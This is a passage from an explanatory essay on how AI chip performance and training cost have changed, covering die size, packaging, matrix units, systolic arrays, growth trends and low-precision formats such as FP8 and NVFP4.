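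TSMC's wafers also appear to have become more expensive. The company's sales rose from NT$2.89 trillion in 2024 to NT$3.81 trillion in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC reports record high sales for 2025, up over 31%* (2026). It shipped 12.9 million wafers in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report*, and 15.02 million in 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)*. Revenue per wafer therefore rose by about 13%. Some of that increase reflects customers moving to newer, more expensive processes, so it overstates the rise in the price of any one kind of wafer.

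People who said around 2020 that Moore's law had ended were close to right about cost but wrong about density, which was still growing, though at less than half the old pace. However, the strict version of the law is about the number of transistors per chip, which manufacturers can raise without making transistors smaller.

### More silicon in each package

The simplest way to add transistors is to enlarge the die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer. The machine that prints the circuits limits the die's size, because it can expose only about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. Nvidia's largest dies have been close to that limit for years. At the estimated N5 price, a die of this size uses less than $200 worth of wafer before losses, a small part of a leading accelerator's price. A chip designer can therefore afford to use a lot of silicon even if transistors no longer get cheaper.

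Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If a process leaves one random defect per 10 cm² on average, an 8 cm² die has a 45% chance of having none (e^−0.8), and a 4 cm² die has a 67% chance (e^−0.4). Nvidia deals with this partly by including spare cores, so that it can switch off a defective one and still sell the chip. The full design of its H100 GPU has 18,432 ordinary 32-bit cores, but the versions on sale have 16,896 or 14,592 (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

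Another method is to put several dies in one package. In the example above, two 4 cm² dies have the same area as one 8 cm² die, but 67% of the silicon is usable instead of 45%. Nvidia placed two dies on one board in 2012, but they communicated through a slow switch. Since the Blackwell generation of 2024, it has joined two dies, each near the size limit, with a link fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU. In a conference report, 3D InCites put the capacity of a single chip at about 100 billion transistors at the end of 2023 and expected packages to exceed a trillion between 2028 and 2030. At that rate, the number of transistors per package would double every one and a half to two years, which is about the pace of Moore's law, with most of the increase coming from more silicon.

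Stacking memory dies puts more memory near the processor. In high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of several dies sits beside the processor in the same package and connects to it through a very wide set of wires. When Nvidia introduced HBM with the P100 in 2016, memory bandwidth rose to 732 gigabytes a second, from 333 in the best data-centre GPU of the previous generation. HBM bandwidth has since grown by about 27% a year, although memory cells have shrunk slowly, with density roughly doubling each decade.

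None of these methods makes transistors cheaper, since two dies use twice as much wafer and roughly twice as much power as one. Any saving has to come from fewer defective dies, less time spent waiting for data, or a design that does more work with each transistor.

### The energy cost of an instruction

A general-purpose processor spends very little of its energy on arithmetic. It also has to fetch each instruction from memory, decode it, find the numbers it refers to and store the result. A complex processor core uses about 250 picojoules per instruction, while adding two 16-bit integers takes 0.032 picojoules, according to *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers. On these figures, the addition accounts for about 1/8,000 of the energy.

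GPUs have much less overhead, but it still accounts for most of the energy used by a simple instruction. Dally estimates the overhead at 30 picojoules per GPU instruction, whatever arithmetic the instruction performs. The table gives the shares of energy calculated from his estimates, which are for an old 45 nm process.

| Nvidia instruction | Work done | Arithmetic | Overhead | Overhead as a share of the total |
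|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA | One 16-bit multiplication and addition | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 95% |
| HDP4A | Four 16-bit multiplications, summed | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 83% |
| HMMA | Multiplication of small 16-bit matrices | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 21% |
| IMMA | Multiplication of small 8-bit matrices | 160 pJ | 30 pJ | 16% |

The arithmetic uses about the same energy however the chip groups it, so the saving comes from spreading each instruction's overhead over more operations. If an HMMA instruction performs 64 multiply-adds, as Nvidia's first matrix unit did in a clock cycle, each one uses about 2.2 picojoules including overhead (140 ÷ 64), compared with 31.5 for a separate HFMA. This reduces the energy per multiply-add 14-fold without any change to the transistors. When heat limits a chip's speed, designers can use such a saving directly to make the chip faster.

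Moving data also uses a lot of energy. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit, 50 from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip and 640 from memory off the chip. Multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7 picojoules. An efficient chip therefore uses each number many times before it fetches another, and matrix multiplication is unusually well suited to this.

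### A GPU matrix unit

Nvidia introduced its matrix unit, the tensor core, with the V100 in 2017. The first version took two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers, A and B, multiplied them and added a third matrix, C. A single operation works as follows:

1. The unit reads the three matrices, which contain 48 numbers in total.
2. For each position in the result, it takes a row of A and a column of B and multiplies them element by element, which requires four multiplications.
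3. It adds the four products to the number already at that position in C. C and the result can be 32-bit, to keep rounding errors from building up.
4. The circuit does this for all 16 positions in parallel, so it completes 16 × 4 = 64 multiply-adds in one clock cycle and writes 16 results.

An ordinary core would need 64 separate multiply-adds to do the same work. Each would read three numbers and write one, for a total of 192 reads and 64 writes. The matrix unit needs 48 reads and 16 writes.

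To multiply large matrices, software cuts them into blocks. It keeps one block of the result in place as C and feeds in the matching pairs of blocks from A and B until the sum is complete. Larger blocks require fewer reads for the same amount of arithmetic, because multiplying two n × n blocks and adding the result to C takes n³ multiply-adds but only 3n² input numbers. Doubling n doubles the arithmetic per number read, which is why later tensor cores work on larger blocks.

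Comparing Nvidia's GPUs with those of AMD, its main competitor, helps to separate the effect of the matrix unit from that of better transistors. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the two companies' best data-centre GPUs of 2017 had similar peak rates in 32-bit arithmetic, for which neither had matrix units. In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's V100 was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's GPU. AMD added matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its best GPU was slightly faster than Nvidia's in 16-bit arithmetic.

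### A TPU systolic array

Google's TPU applies the same idea on a larger scale. Its main component is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours. Usually, each cell holds one of the network's parameters, while inputs move from left to right and partial sums move from top to bottom.

A grid of four cells can show the process. The top row holds the parameters 1 and 2, and the bottom row holds 3 and 4. The inputs are the pairs (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first number of each pair enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one clock tick later.

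| Tick | Top left (1) | Top right (2) | Bottom left (3) | Bottom right (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 6 × 3 + 5 = **23** | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 8 × 3 + 7 = **31** | 6 × 4 + 10 = **34** |
| 4 | | | | 8 × 4 + 14 = **46** |

The bold numbers are the finished results that leave the bottom of the grid, 23 and 34 for the first pair and 31 and 46 for the second. The chip reads each input from memory once, and every cell in the row uses it. It also loads each parameter once and keeps it in place for all the inputs. The partial sums never go back to memory, and the cells don't need a separate instruction for each multiplication. Google's first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 cells, so it used each input in 256 multiplications.

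Half of the places in the table are empty because the grid needs time to fill and drain. An n × n grid takes m + 2n − 2 ticks to process m sets of inputs. With 256 cells on a side and 1,000 sets of inputs, it takes 1,510 ticks and its cells are busy 66% of the time. With 100,000 sets, they are busy more than 99% of the time. Systolic arrays are therefore very efficient for large matrix multiplications but poor at most other tasks. Training a neural network consists largely of such multiplications, which is why giving up generality brought such large gains.

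### Dividing up a thousandfold gain

In the same talk, Dally compared the peak rates of Nvidia chips over ten years. The K20X of 2012 could perform 3.94 trillion operations a second and the H100 of 2022 4,000 trillion, about a thousand times as many. He attributed the increase to four factors. Because the factors multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total gain |
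|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 | 40% |
| Instructions that do more work, including matrix units | 12.5 | 37% |
| Smaller transistors, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) | 2 | 10% |

This is a manufacturer's account of its own products, and the thousandfold figure is for inference, the use of a model after training. The figure also assumes 8-bit arithmetic and includes a doubling for sparsity, which requires at least two of every four consecutive numbers to be zero. With 16-bit arithmetic and no sparsity, the H100's peak is about 1,000 trillion operations a second. That is 250 times the K20X's 32-bit rate, a gain of about 74% a year.

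Dally gives the manufacturing process a small factor, but smaller transistors also provided much of the room that matrix units need for their multipliers. Transistor density rose about ninefold between 28 nm and N5. Dally's slides do not explain how he separated the effect of the process from that of specialised hardware, and dividing the credit differently could give the process a larger share. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, for example, names smaller transistors and more cores as the main reasons why GPUs improved. Higher power consumption also helped, though it is not among Dally's factors.

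Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT, including Neil Thompson, the lead author of the 2020 forecast, measured the trend independently. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each characteristic. The speed curves use the tensor-core rate for chips that have tensor cores, and exclude any speed-up from sparsity.

| Characteristic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
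|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit rate | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Peak 32-bit rate | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Price at release | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 years |

At 62% a year, the peak 16-bit rate rises about 127-fold in a decade. Doubling every two years would raise it 32-fold, and growing at the rate of transistor density since 2018 would raise it about 4-fold. Counting only the fastest GPU of each year, the MIT group found growth of 69% a year, slightly slower than that of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Moore's law and Dennard scaling were both at their strongest.

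The study is independent in its choice of chips and its method, but most of its data come from Nvidia's documents. The figures are peak rates at a clock speed that a chip can hold only briefly. Memory has also fallen behind arithmetic, as the table shows. An H100 can perform nearly 300 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its HBM. If a program cannot reuse its data that many times, the matrix units sit idle while they wait for more.

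The MIT group excluded 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic to avoid mixing formats, and this makes a large difference. Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second in 2016 to 20,000 trillion in 2024, but the first figure is for 16-bit numbers and the second is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. At the growth rate the group measured, the gain over eight years would be about 48-fold. Even the 16-bit trend contains one change of format, because chips before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware and the group used their 32-bit rates.

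Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit performance grew by only 36% a year. Its estimate covers more kinds of chip and treats ordinary cores and matrix units as separate series, so the jump from one to the other does not count as growth. The higher rate better describes what buyers of Nvidia's data-centre chips received, but the lower one may be safer for predicting the next ten years, because Nvidia can introduce matrix units only once.

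### Diminishing returns

That jump is central to the objection to relying on specialised chips. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020) that once transistors stop shrinking, improvement has to come from software, algorithms and chip design. They expected these gains to be irregular and to get smaller as engineers used up the best opportunities. Fuchs and Wentzlaff had gone further in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019). A specialised design arranges a limited number of transistors to solve a particular problem, and once designers have found a good arrangement, they can improve it little without more transistors. Specialisation can therefore make good use of transistor scaling, but it cannot replace it for long.

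According to Dally's energy figures, replacing single multiply-adds with matrix instructions reduced the overhead from 95% of the energy to 21%, and to 16% for 8-bit numbers. Removing the remaining overhead completely would reduce the energy used by a 16-bit matrix instruction from 140 picojoules to 110. Further redesign of the instructions could therefore let a chip do at most 1.27 times as much work with the same energy, compared with the earlier 14-fold gain.

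The peak rates of Nvidia's leading chips show both the jump and what followed it. All rates are for 16-bit numbers without sparsity, except the K20X's, which is for 32-bit numbers because that chip couldn't do 16-bit arithmetic. The A100 and B300 rates come from halving their rates for 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast.

| Chip | Year | Peak rate (trillion operations a second) | Growth factor per year since the previous chip |
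|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.9 | |
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 1.5 |
| V100 (first matrix units) | 2017 | 125 | 5.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 1.4 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| B300 (two dies) | 2025 | 2,250 | 1.3 |

The V100 was nearly six times as fast as its predecessor of a year earlier, and no later chip came close to repeating that. But the leading chip kept getting faster after this one-time gain, contrary to a strict reading of the argument. From the V100 to the B300, the peak rate rose 18-fold in eight years, doubling about every 1.9 years. That is almost exactly the pace of Moore's law, while transistor density took more than twice as long to double.

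Thompson and colleagues were wrong to expect little from specialised chips after 2020, even though the largest single gain had already come. The peak rate of Nvidia's best chip rose about sevenfold between 2020 and 2025. Larger matrix units, denser processes, a second die and higher power all contributed. Nvidia also gave up other uses of the chip. The B300 has few of the 64-bit units that scientific computing needs, presumably because Nvidia wanted the space for AI arithmetic.

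The most recent step, from the H100 to the B300, looks more like the predicted wall. Both chips use closely related versions of TSMC's 5 nm family, so the B300 gained little from smaller transistors. In three years the peak 16-bit rate rose 2.25-fold, but the B300 has two dies, each only about 12% faster than the H100's single die. Power rose from 700 to 1,100 watts, so work per unit of energy increased by about 43%. Based on Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument, we would expect such limited gains from a mature design on an almost unchanged process. A move to N3 would give designers more transistors, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the slowdown will last.

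Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the growth they measured will continue, because much of it came from techniques such as multi-die packages and shorter numbers, whose benefits may soon diminish. Shorter numbers still greatly increase the advertised rate. In 4-bit arithmetic, the B300 peaks at 14,000 trillion operations a second, seven times the highest rate of the H100 without sparsity.

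## Lower-precision arithmetic

A chip that performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second makes training cheaper only if a network can still learn using such low-precision arithmetic. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser doubted that chipmakers could make much more progress by removing bits. They wrote that the techniques were "quickly reaching practical limitations" and that AI performance would eventually suffer. GPT-3 had used 16-bit numbers. By 2026, Nvidia had trained a model with 550 billion parameters mostly in 4-bit arithmetic.

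### Sign, exponent and mantissa

Chips store the numbers in a neural network in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several bits hold an exponent (a power of two), and the remaining bits, the mantissa, hold the digits after the point:

value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^exponent

For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², or 1.101 × 2² in binary, so its mantissa is 101. The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and the mantissa bits determine how close together neighbouring numbers are. With three mantissa bits, the next number above 6.5 is 7, so the chip rounds 6.6 to 6.5.

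The shortest formats are named for their bit counts, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. The last column of the table shows how many pairs of bits a chip must multiply to get the product of two mantissas.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Largest step between neighbours | Bit pairs per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.00001% | 576 |
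| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.1% | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.8% | 64 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 25% | 9 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 12.5% | 16 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 50% | 4 |

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their mantissas, combining every digit of one mantissa with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication on paper. An FP32 mantissa has 24 bits, including a leading 1 that the format doesn't store, so the circuit combines 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of bits. An FP16 mantissa has 11, so it combines 11 × 11 = 121. Halving the length of the number therefore shrinks this part of the multiplier to about a fifth. Dally estimated that moving from 32-bit to 8-bit formats made Nvidia's chips 16 times as fast, which also matches the square of the reduction in length, (32 ÷ 8)² = 16.

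Lower precision shrinks the multipliers more than the rest of the chip, because wires and memory shrink only in proportion to the number of bits, and the circuits that add up the products still work at higher precision. On Nvidia's H100, the peak rate doubles from about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers to 1,980 trillion with 8-bit ones. Halving the number of bits also halves memory traffic. A network with 10 billion parameters takes up 40 gigabytes in FP32, 20 in FP16 and 10 in FP8. A chip that spends much of its time waiting for data can therefore run faster even if its arithmetic does not.

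Chipmakers usually introduced shorter formats together with other improvements, so the formats' own effect is easy to overestimate. In Epoch AI's data, the V100 performs about 16 trillion operations a second in FP32 and 31 trillion in FP16 on its ordinary cores, but about 125 trillion in FP16 on its matrix units. The shorter format doubled the rate, and the matrix units then quadrupled it.

### Mixed-precision training

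In each training step, the network processes some examples, and the software calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. The software then works backwards through the network to calculate a gradient for each weight, or parameter. The gradient shows how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. The software multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight.

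Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, showed how to do most of this work in FP16 without losing accuracy. One step of their method works as follows:

1. The software keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and makes a rounded FP16 copy for the step.
2. The chip multiplies FP16 numbers but adds up the products in FP32.
3. Before working backwards, the software multiplies the loss by a constant, which makes every gradient larger by the same factor.
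4. The software divides the gradients by that constant and uses them to update the FP32 master copy.

The master copy is necessary because each update is tiny compared with the weight. Just above 1, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart. If a weight is 1 and each update is 0.0001, FP16 rounds every result back to 1, so a thousand updates leave the weight at 1 instead of raising it to 1.1. When Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech recogniser without the master copy, its accuracy was 80% lower than the FP32 version's.

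Adding in FP32 prevents a similar error in long sums. If a chip adds a series of ones in FP16, the total stops at 2,048 because the format cannot store 2,049 and the chip rounds it back down.

Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a constant to keep very small gradients from becoming zero in FP16, which rounds anything much smaller than 2^-24, or about 0.00000006, to zero. In one object-detection network, training failed without the gradients between 2^-27 and 2^-24. Multiplying the loss by 8 moved them into the range that FP16 can store, and the network then scored 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32. If the constant is too large, the biggest gradients overflow, so current software adjusts it automatically. The software skips a step that overflows and lowers the constant, then raises it again after a series of successful steps, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

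Narang and colleagues tested six image classifiers. Five scored slightly higher in mixed precision than in FP32, and the sixth scored 0.01 percentage points lower. Their speech models, with up to 215 million parameters, also did slightly better in mixed precision. These networks are tiny by current standards, but the method became routine for much larger ones. Many laboratories now use Google's BF16 format, which needs no loss scaling because it has the same exponent range as FP32 (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). But it has only seven mantissa bits, which makes the FP32 master copy even more important.

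### A shared scale for each block

Eight-bit formats have too little range or too little precision to hold all of a network's numbers directly, and FP4 can store only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Software therefore divides the numbers by a scale before rounding and multiplies by it afterwards. If the scale is the largest number divided by 6, the largest number becomes 6 and the numbers use FP4's whole range.

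A single scale for a large matrix works badly when the matrix contains a few very large numbers, which neural networks often produce. Newer methods give each small block of numbers its own scale. The example below has two blocks of four numbers. A single scale for all eight would be 12 ÷ 6 = 2. Separate scales would be 0.24 ÷ 6 = 0.04 for the first block and 2 for the second.

| Block | Original number | After rounding with one scale | After rounding with a scale per block |
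|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| A | −0.11 | 0 | −0.12 |
| A | 0.09 | 0 | 0.08 |
| A | 0.015 | 0 | 0.02 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | −5.2 | −6 | −6 |
| B | 3.3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

With the shared scale, −0.11 becomes −0.11 ÷ 2 = −0.055, which rounds to 0 in FP4. With its own block's scale, it becomes −0.11 ÷ 0.04 = −2.75, which rounds to −3 and converts back to −3 × 0.04 = −0.12. Unless the blocks have separate scales, a single large number in block B makes every value in block A round to 0.

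Real blocks are larger than those in the example. MXFP4, an industry-standard format, uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scales. Block A's scale would therefore be 0.0625 instead of 0.04, and 0.015 would still become zero. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16. It stores each block's scale in FP8, which allows finer steps, and adds one FP32 scale for the whole matrix. It would store the scale of 0.04 as 0.0402. The block scales also take up space, so NVFP4 needs 4.5 bits per number (4 + 8 ÷ 16) and MXFP4 needs 4.25.

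Block scales alone were not enough for stable training. Nvidia described three further techniques in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025):

- **Stochastic rounding.** The chip rounds gradients up or down at random, with a higher chance for the nearer number. It rounds 2.25 to 2 three-quarters of the time and to 3 otherwise, so the average stays at 2.25 and small errors don't build up in one direction.
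- **Hadamard transforms.** Before some multiplications, the software mixes the numbers in each group so that an unusually large one spreads over the others. In a group of four, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). The software mixes both matrices in a way that cancels out in their product.
- **Square blocks for weights.** The forward and backward passes read a weight matrix in different directions, so ordinary blocks would round the same weight in two ways. Blocks of 16 by 16 give both passes the same rounded weights.

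Nvidia also left about 15% of the network's layers in higher precision. When it put every large matrix multiplication into FP4, training failed.

### Evidence from large training runs

Researchers usually test a shorter number format by training the same model on the same data in both that format and a longer one, then comparing the losses. Language models train on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

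| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Short format | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek test model | 16 billion | 1.33 trillion | FP8 | BF16 | Below 0.25% |
| DeepSeek test model | 230 billion | About 0.9 trillion | FP8 | BF16 | Below 0.25% |
| Nvidia test model | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | About 1.5% |
| Nvidia test model | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | FP8 | Below 1%, then just over 1.5% |
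| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | Short BF16 continuations | Below 0.4% on average |

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published the FP8 comparisons in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It ran them before using FP8 to train V3, which has 671 billion parameters. According to DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no earlier large open-source model had been trained in FP8, although Nvidia's software had supported the format for some time.

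Keeping the gap small took a lot of engineering. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 numbers its own scale and wrote special software to work around a weakness in Nvidia's chips, which kept only 14 bits when adding up FP8 products. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) treats this as evidence that earlier FP8 methods were too unstable to save money, and warns that a method may work well only on the models used to tune it. Anyone who judged 8-bit training by the methods available in early 2022 therefore had some reason to be sceptical.

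Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model provides the longest complete comparison in the table. The gap between its NVFP4 and FP8 versions stayed below 1% for most of the run and grew towards the end, when the learning rate fell. The two versions scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% for NVFP4 and 62.62% for FP8). NVFP4 did worse on coding, averaging 56.7% to FP8's 59.5%, a difference Nvidia suspected was noise.

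Other tests suggest that the gap depends on the model and the method. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the gap was below 1% for a small mixture-of-experts model and below 0.6% for a larger one. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a gap of 0.94% with Nvidia's method and 0.59% after adding a correction.

The two largest runs date from 2026. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one of them, in which Nvidia trained a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. Training remained stable, but by the end 7% of the gradients were exactly zero. In a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16, and their number returned to normal when Nvidia switched to BF16.

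*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, that Nvidia trained in NVFP4. After 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, Nvidia copied the model, trained each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens, and compared its loss with that of the NVFP4 version. The NVFP4 loss ended up 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03% higher, respectively. These tests measure the gain from switching to BF16 late in training, not what a complete BF16 run would have achieved, so the true gap could be larger. At one point the loss began to diverge, but it did so in BF16 as well, which suggests that NVFP4 was not the cause.

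Most of the evidence on 4-bit arithmetic comes from researchers at Nvidia, which sells the chips that use NVFP4. However, Nvidia also used the format for entire models that it then released, which is a stronger test than a small experiment.

### The A100 and the V100

Lohn and Musser assumed constant prices partly because Nvidia's A100 of 2020 provided only 5% more FLOPS per dollar than the V100 of 2017. They gave the inputs in a footnote, so the comparison is easy to repeat. Both rental prices are Google Cloud's, and the 16-bit rates are for matrix units.

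| | V100 | A100 | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $2.48 | $2.939 | |
| Peak 32-bit rate (trillion a second) | 15.7 | 19.5 | |
| 32-bit FLOP per dollar | 2.3 × 10^16 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 5% |
| Peak 16-bit rate (trillion a second) | 125 | 312 | |
| 16-bit FLOP per dollar | 1.8 × 10^17 | 3.8 × 10^17 | 111% |

The 5% figure is correct for 32-bit arithmetic. (The footnote gives a range of 14 to 16.4 trillion operations per second for the V100, and the 5% comes from using 15.7 trillion.) In the 16-bit matrix arithmetic that laboratories were using for large models, a dollar bought 2.1 times as much computation on the A100 as on the V100. The chips came out a little under three years apart, so price-performance doubled about every 2.7 years. That is slower than Moore's law but faster than the four-year doubling that Lohn and Musser used as their middle case.

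They knew that newer chips trained models two to three times faster than those of 2017, but they attributed this to lower precision. Lower precision doesn't explain the A100's gain over the V100, because the V100 could already do 16-bit matrix arithmetic and the A100 did it 2.5 times as fast in the same format.

Lohn and Musser based their starting price on 16-bit arithmetic but took part of their evidence for a flat trend from another format. Their price of $450 per petaflop/s-day was based on a rate of about 420 trillion operations a second. Google rented TPU v3 chips in groups of four, and Epoch AI lists a single chip at about 120 trillion operations a second in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, so only the 16-bit rate fits.

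The inconsistency had little effect on the forecast. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.7 years, the cost of the largest run doubles 3.53 − 0.37 = 3.16 times a year. It then reaches US GDP after 19.3 ÷ 3.16 = 6.1 years, in early 2027, about eight months later than with constant prices. Starting from the A100's price of about $226 per petaflop/s-day, instead of the TPU's $450, would have added another three to four months.

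### Counting operations in different formats

Comparing only 16-bit rates avoids mixing them with 8-bit and 4-bit rates, which can overstate a chip's progress. An FP4 multiplication gives a much rougher answer than an FP16 one, so doing four times as many does not necessarily make a chip four times as useful. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who left 8-bit and 4-bit rates out of their own trend, make this objection to "Huang's law", a popular claim about the progress of Nvidia's chips that combines rates from FP16 down to FP4. They find that combining these rates nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

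But a 32-bit comparison has the opposite bias. Laboratories buy AI chips mainly for their matrix units and short formats, which FP32 figures leave out, as Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) points out. On average, chips in its data were about 8 times as fast in 16-bit matrix arithmetic as in FP32, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. A laboratory wants a model that performs well at the lowest price and has no reason to care how many bits the chip used. The relevant measure is the cost of reaching a given loss:

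saving = speed-up ÷ extra training needed to reach the same loss

Nvidia's test of an 8-billion-parameter model provides a rough estimate of the extra training needed. The final loss was about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16, and about 1.5% higher with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4, so closing a gap of one percentage point took 1.36 times as many tokens. At that rate, closing a 1.5% gap requires about 1.6 times as many tokens (1.36^1.5), and closing a 0.4% gap requires 1.13 times as many.

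The speed-up is harder to estimate. In Nvidia's specifications, FP4 matrix multiplication runs four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300. A whole training run gains less, because much of the work stays in higher-precision formats and the chip has to convert numbers between formats. The 4-billion-parameter model in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) trained only about 20% faster in NVFP4 than in BF16, as would be expected if the operations that FP4 accelerated had taken about a fifth of the original time.

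| Loss gap | Extra training | Saving with a fourfold speed-up | Saving with a 20% speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.6 times | 2.5 times cheaper | None (a third more expensive) |
| 0.4% | 1.13 times | 3.5 times cheaper | 1.06 times cheaper |

These figures are illustrative, since they apply one small model's exchange rate to other models, and extra data may help less at larger scales. Large models probably gain more speed than Dory because they spend a larger share of their time on matrix multiplication. Laboratories can also avoid much of the extra training by switching to BF16 near the end, as the Dory team did for the last quarter of its 6 trillion tokens. Still, the table shows that a chip's advertised FP4 rate can rise sixfold while the cost of a trained model hardly changes.

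Mixing formats in the cost identity is reasonable if both terms count operations in the same way. OpenAI's compute figures ignored the format. When a laboratory moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, a dollar buys more operations, but the laboratory needs more of them if the model learns less from each one. The total cost reflects both effects. Del Sozzo and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to extrapolating the combined rate, because chipmakers can halve the number of bits used for each value only a few times.

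### How many bits are left to remove

Researchers use scaling laws to estimate how far this can go. A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts the loss from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that training a model in lower precision acts like removing some of its parameters. A model with N parameters then performs like one with N × eff(P) parameters, where eff(P) is a fraction that depends on the number of bits, P. They concluded that training a larger model in lower precision can be cheaper than training a smaller one in higher precision.

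If halving the bits doubles a chip's speed, the same money pays for twice as many parameters on the same data, so each further cut in precision is worthwhile only if the effective share of parameters falls by less than half. Suppose 10 billion parameters perform like 9 billion in one format and like 6 billion in a format with half as many bits. The shorter format is better, because the same budget then trains 20 billion parameters that perform like 12 billion. If 10 billion parameters performed like only 4 billion in the shorter format, the same budget would buy the equivalent of 8 billion, and the longer format would be better.

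*QuEST* (2025) applied this kind of law to models with shortened weights and activations (the numbers that pass between layers). Training remained stable even with a single bit, but about 4 bits gave the best balance of efficiency and quality, slightly better than three and consistently better than longer formats. Kumar and colleagues had found a higher optimum, so the optimum depends partly on the training method and could change again. *Quartet* (2025) extended the comparison to how efficiently each method uses data as well as parameters, and found conditions in which FP4 is the best choice.

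The formula in *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) implies that a model trained in low precision can benefit from only a limited amount of data, and that training beyond that point makes it worse. Larger models, more bits per number and smaller blocks raise the limit. Nvidia's largest run, Nemotron 3 Ultra, shows no sign of having reached it. Nvidia tested a switch to BF16 after 5 trillion, 10 trillion and 16 trillion tokens of training, and the loss gap between the two precisions over the first 5 billion tokens after the switch was 0.27%, 0.28% and 0.25%, respectively. The gap would probably have grown if low precision were making additional data harmful.

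Lohn and Musser were right that precision cuts would eventually reach a limit, but they expected it too early. After they wrote, laboratories halved the length of numbers twice more, from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, which raised peak rates in matrix arithmetic four- to sixfold. Four bits looks close to the limit. Some layers still need longer formats, and more gradients round to zero. The multiplier also has only four pairs of bits to combine, so the circuits around it now matter more.

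Most of the remaining savings will probably come from making whole training runs benefit from FP4's speed. Even if researchers could train large models with single-bit numbers and no loss of quality, precision could halve only twice more, from four bits to one. If each halving doubled the speed, price-performance would rise fourfold, enough to offset about ten months of growth in training compute at its recent rate of five times a year.

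## What a dollar of computing bought

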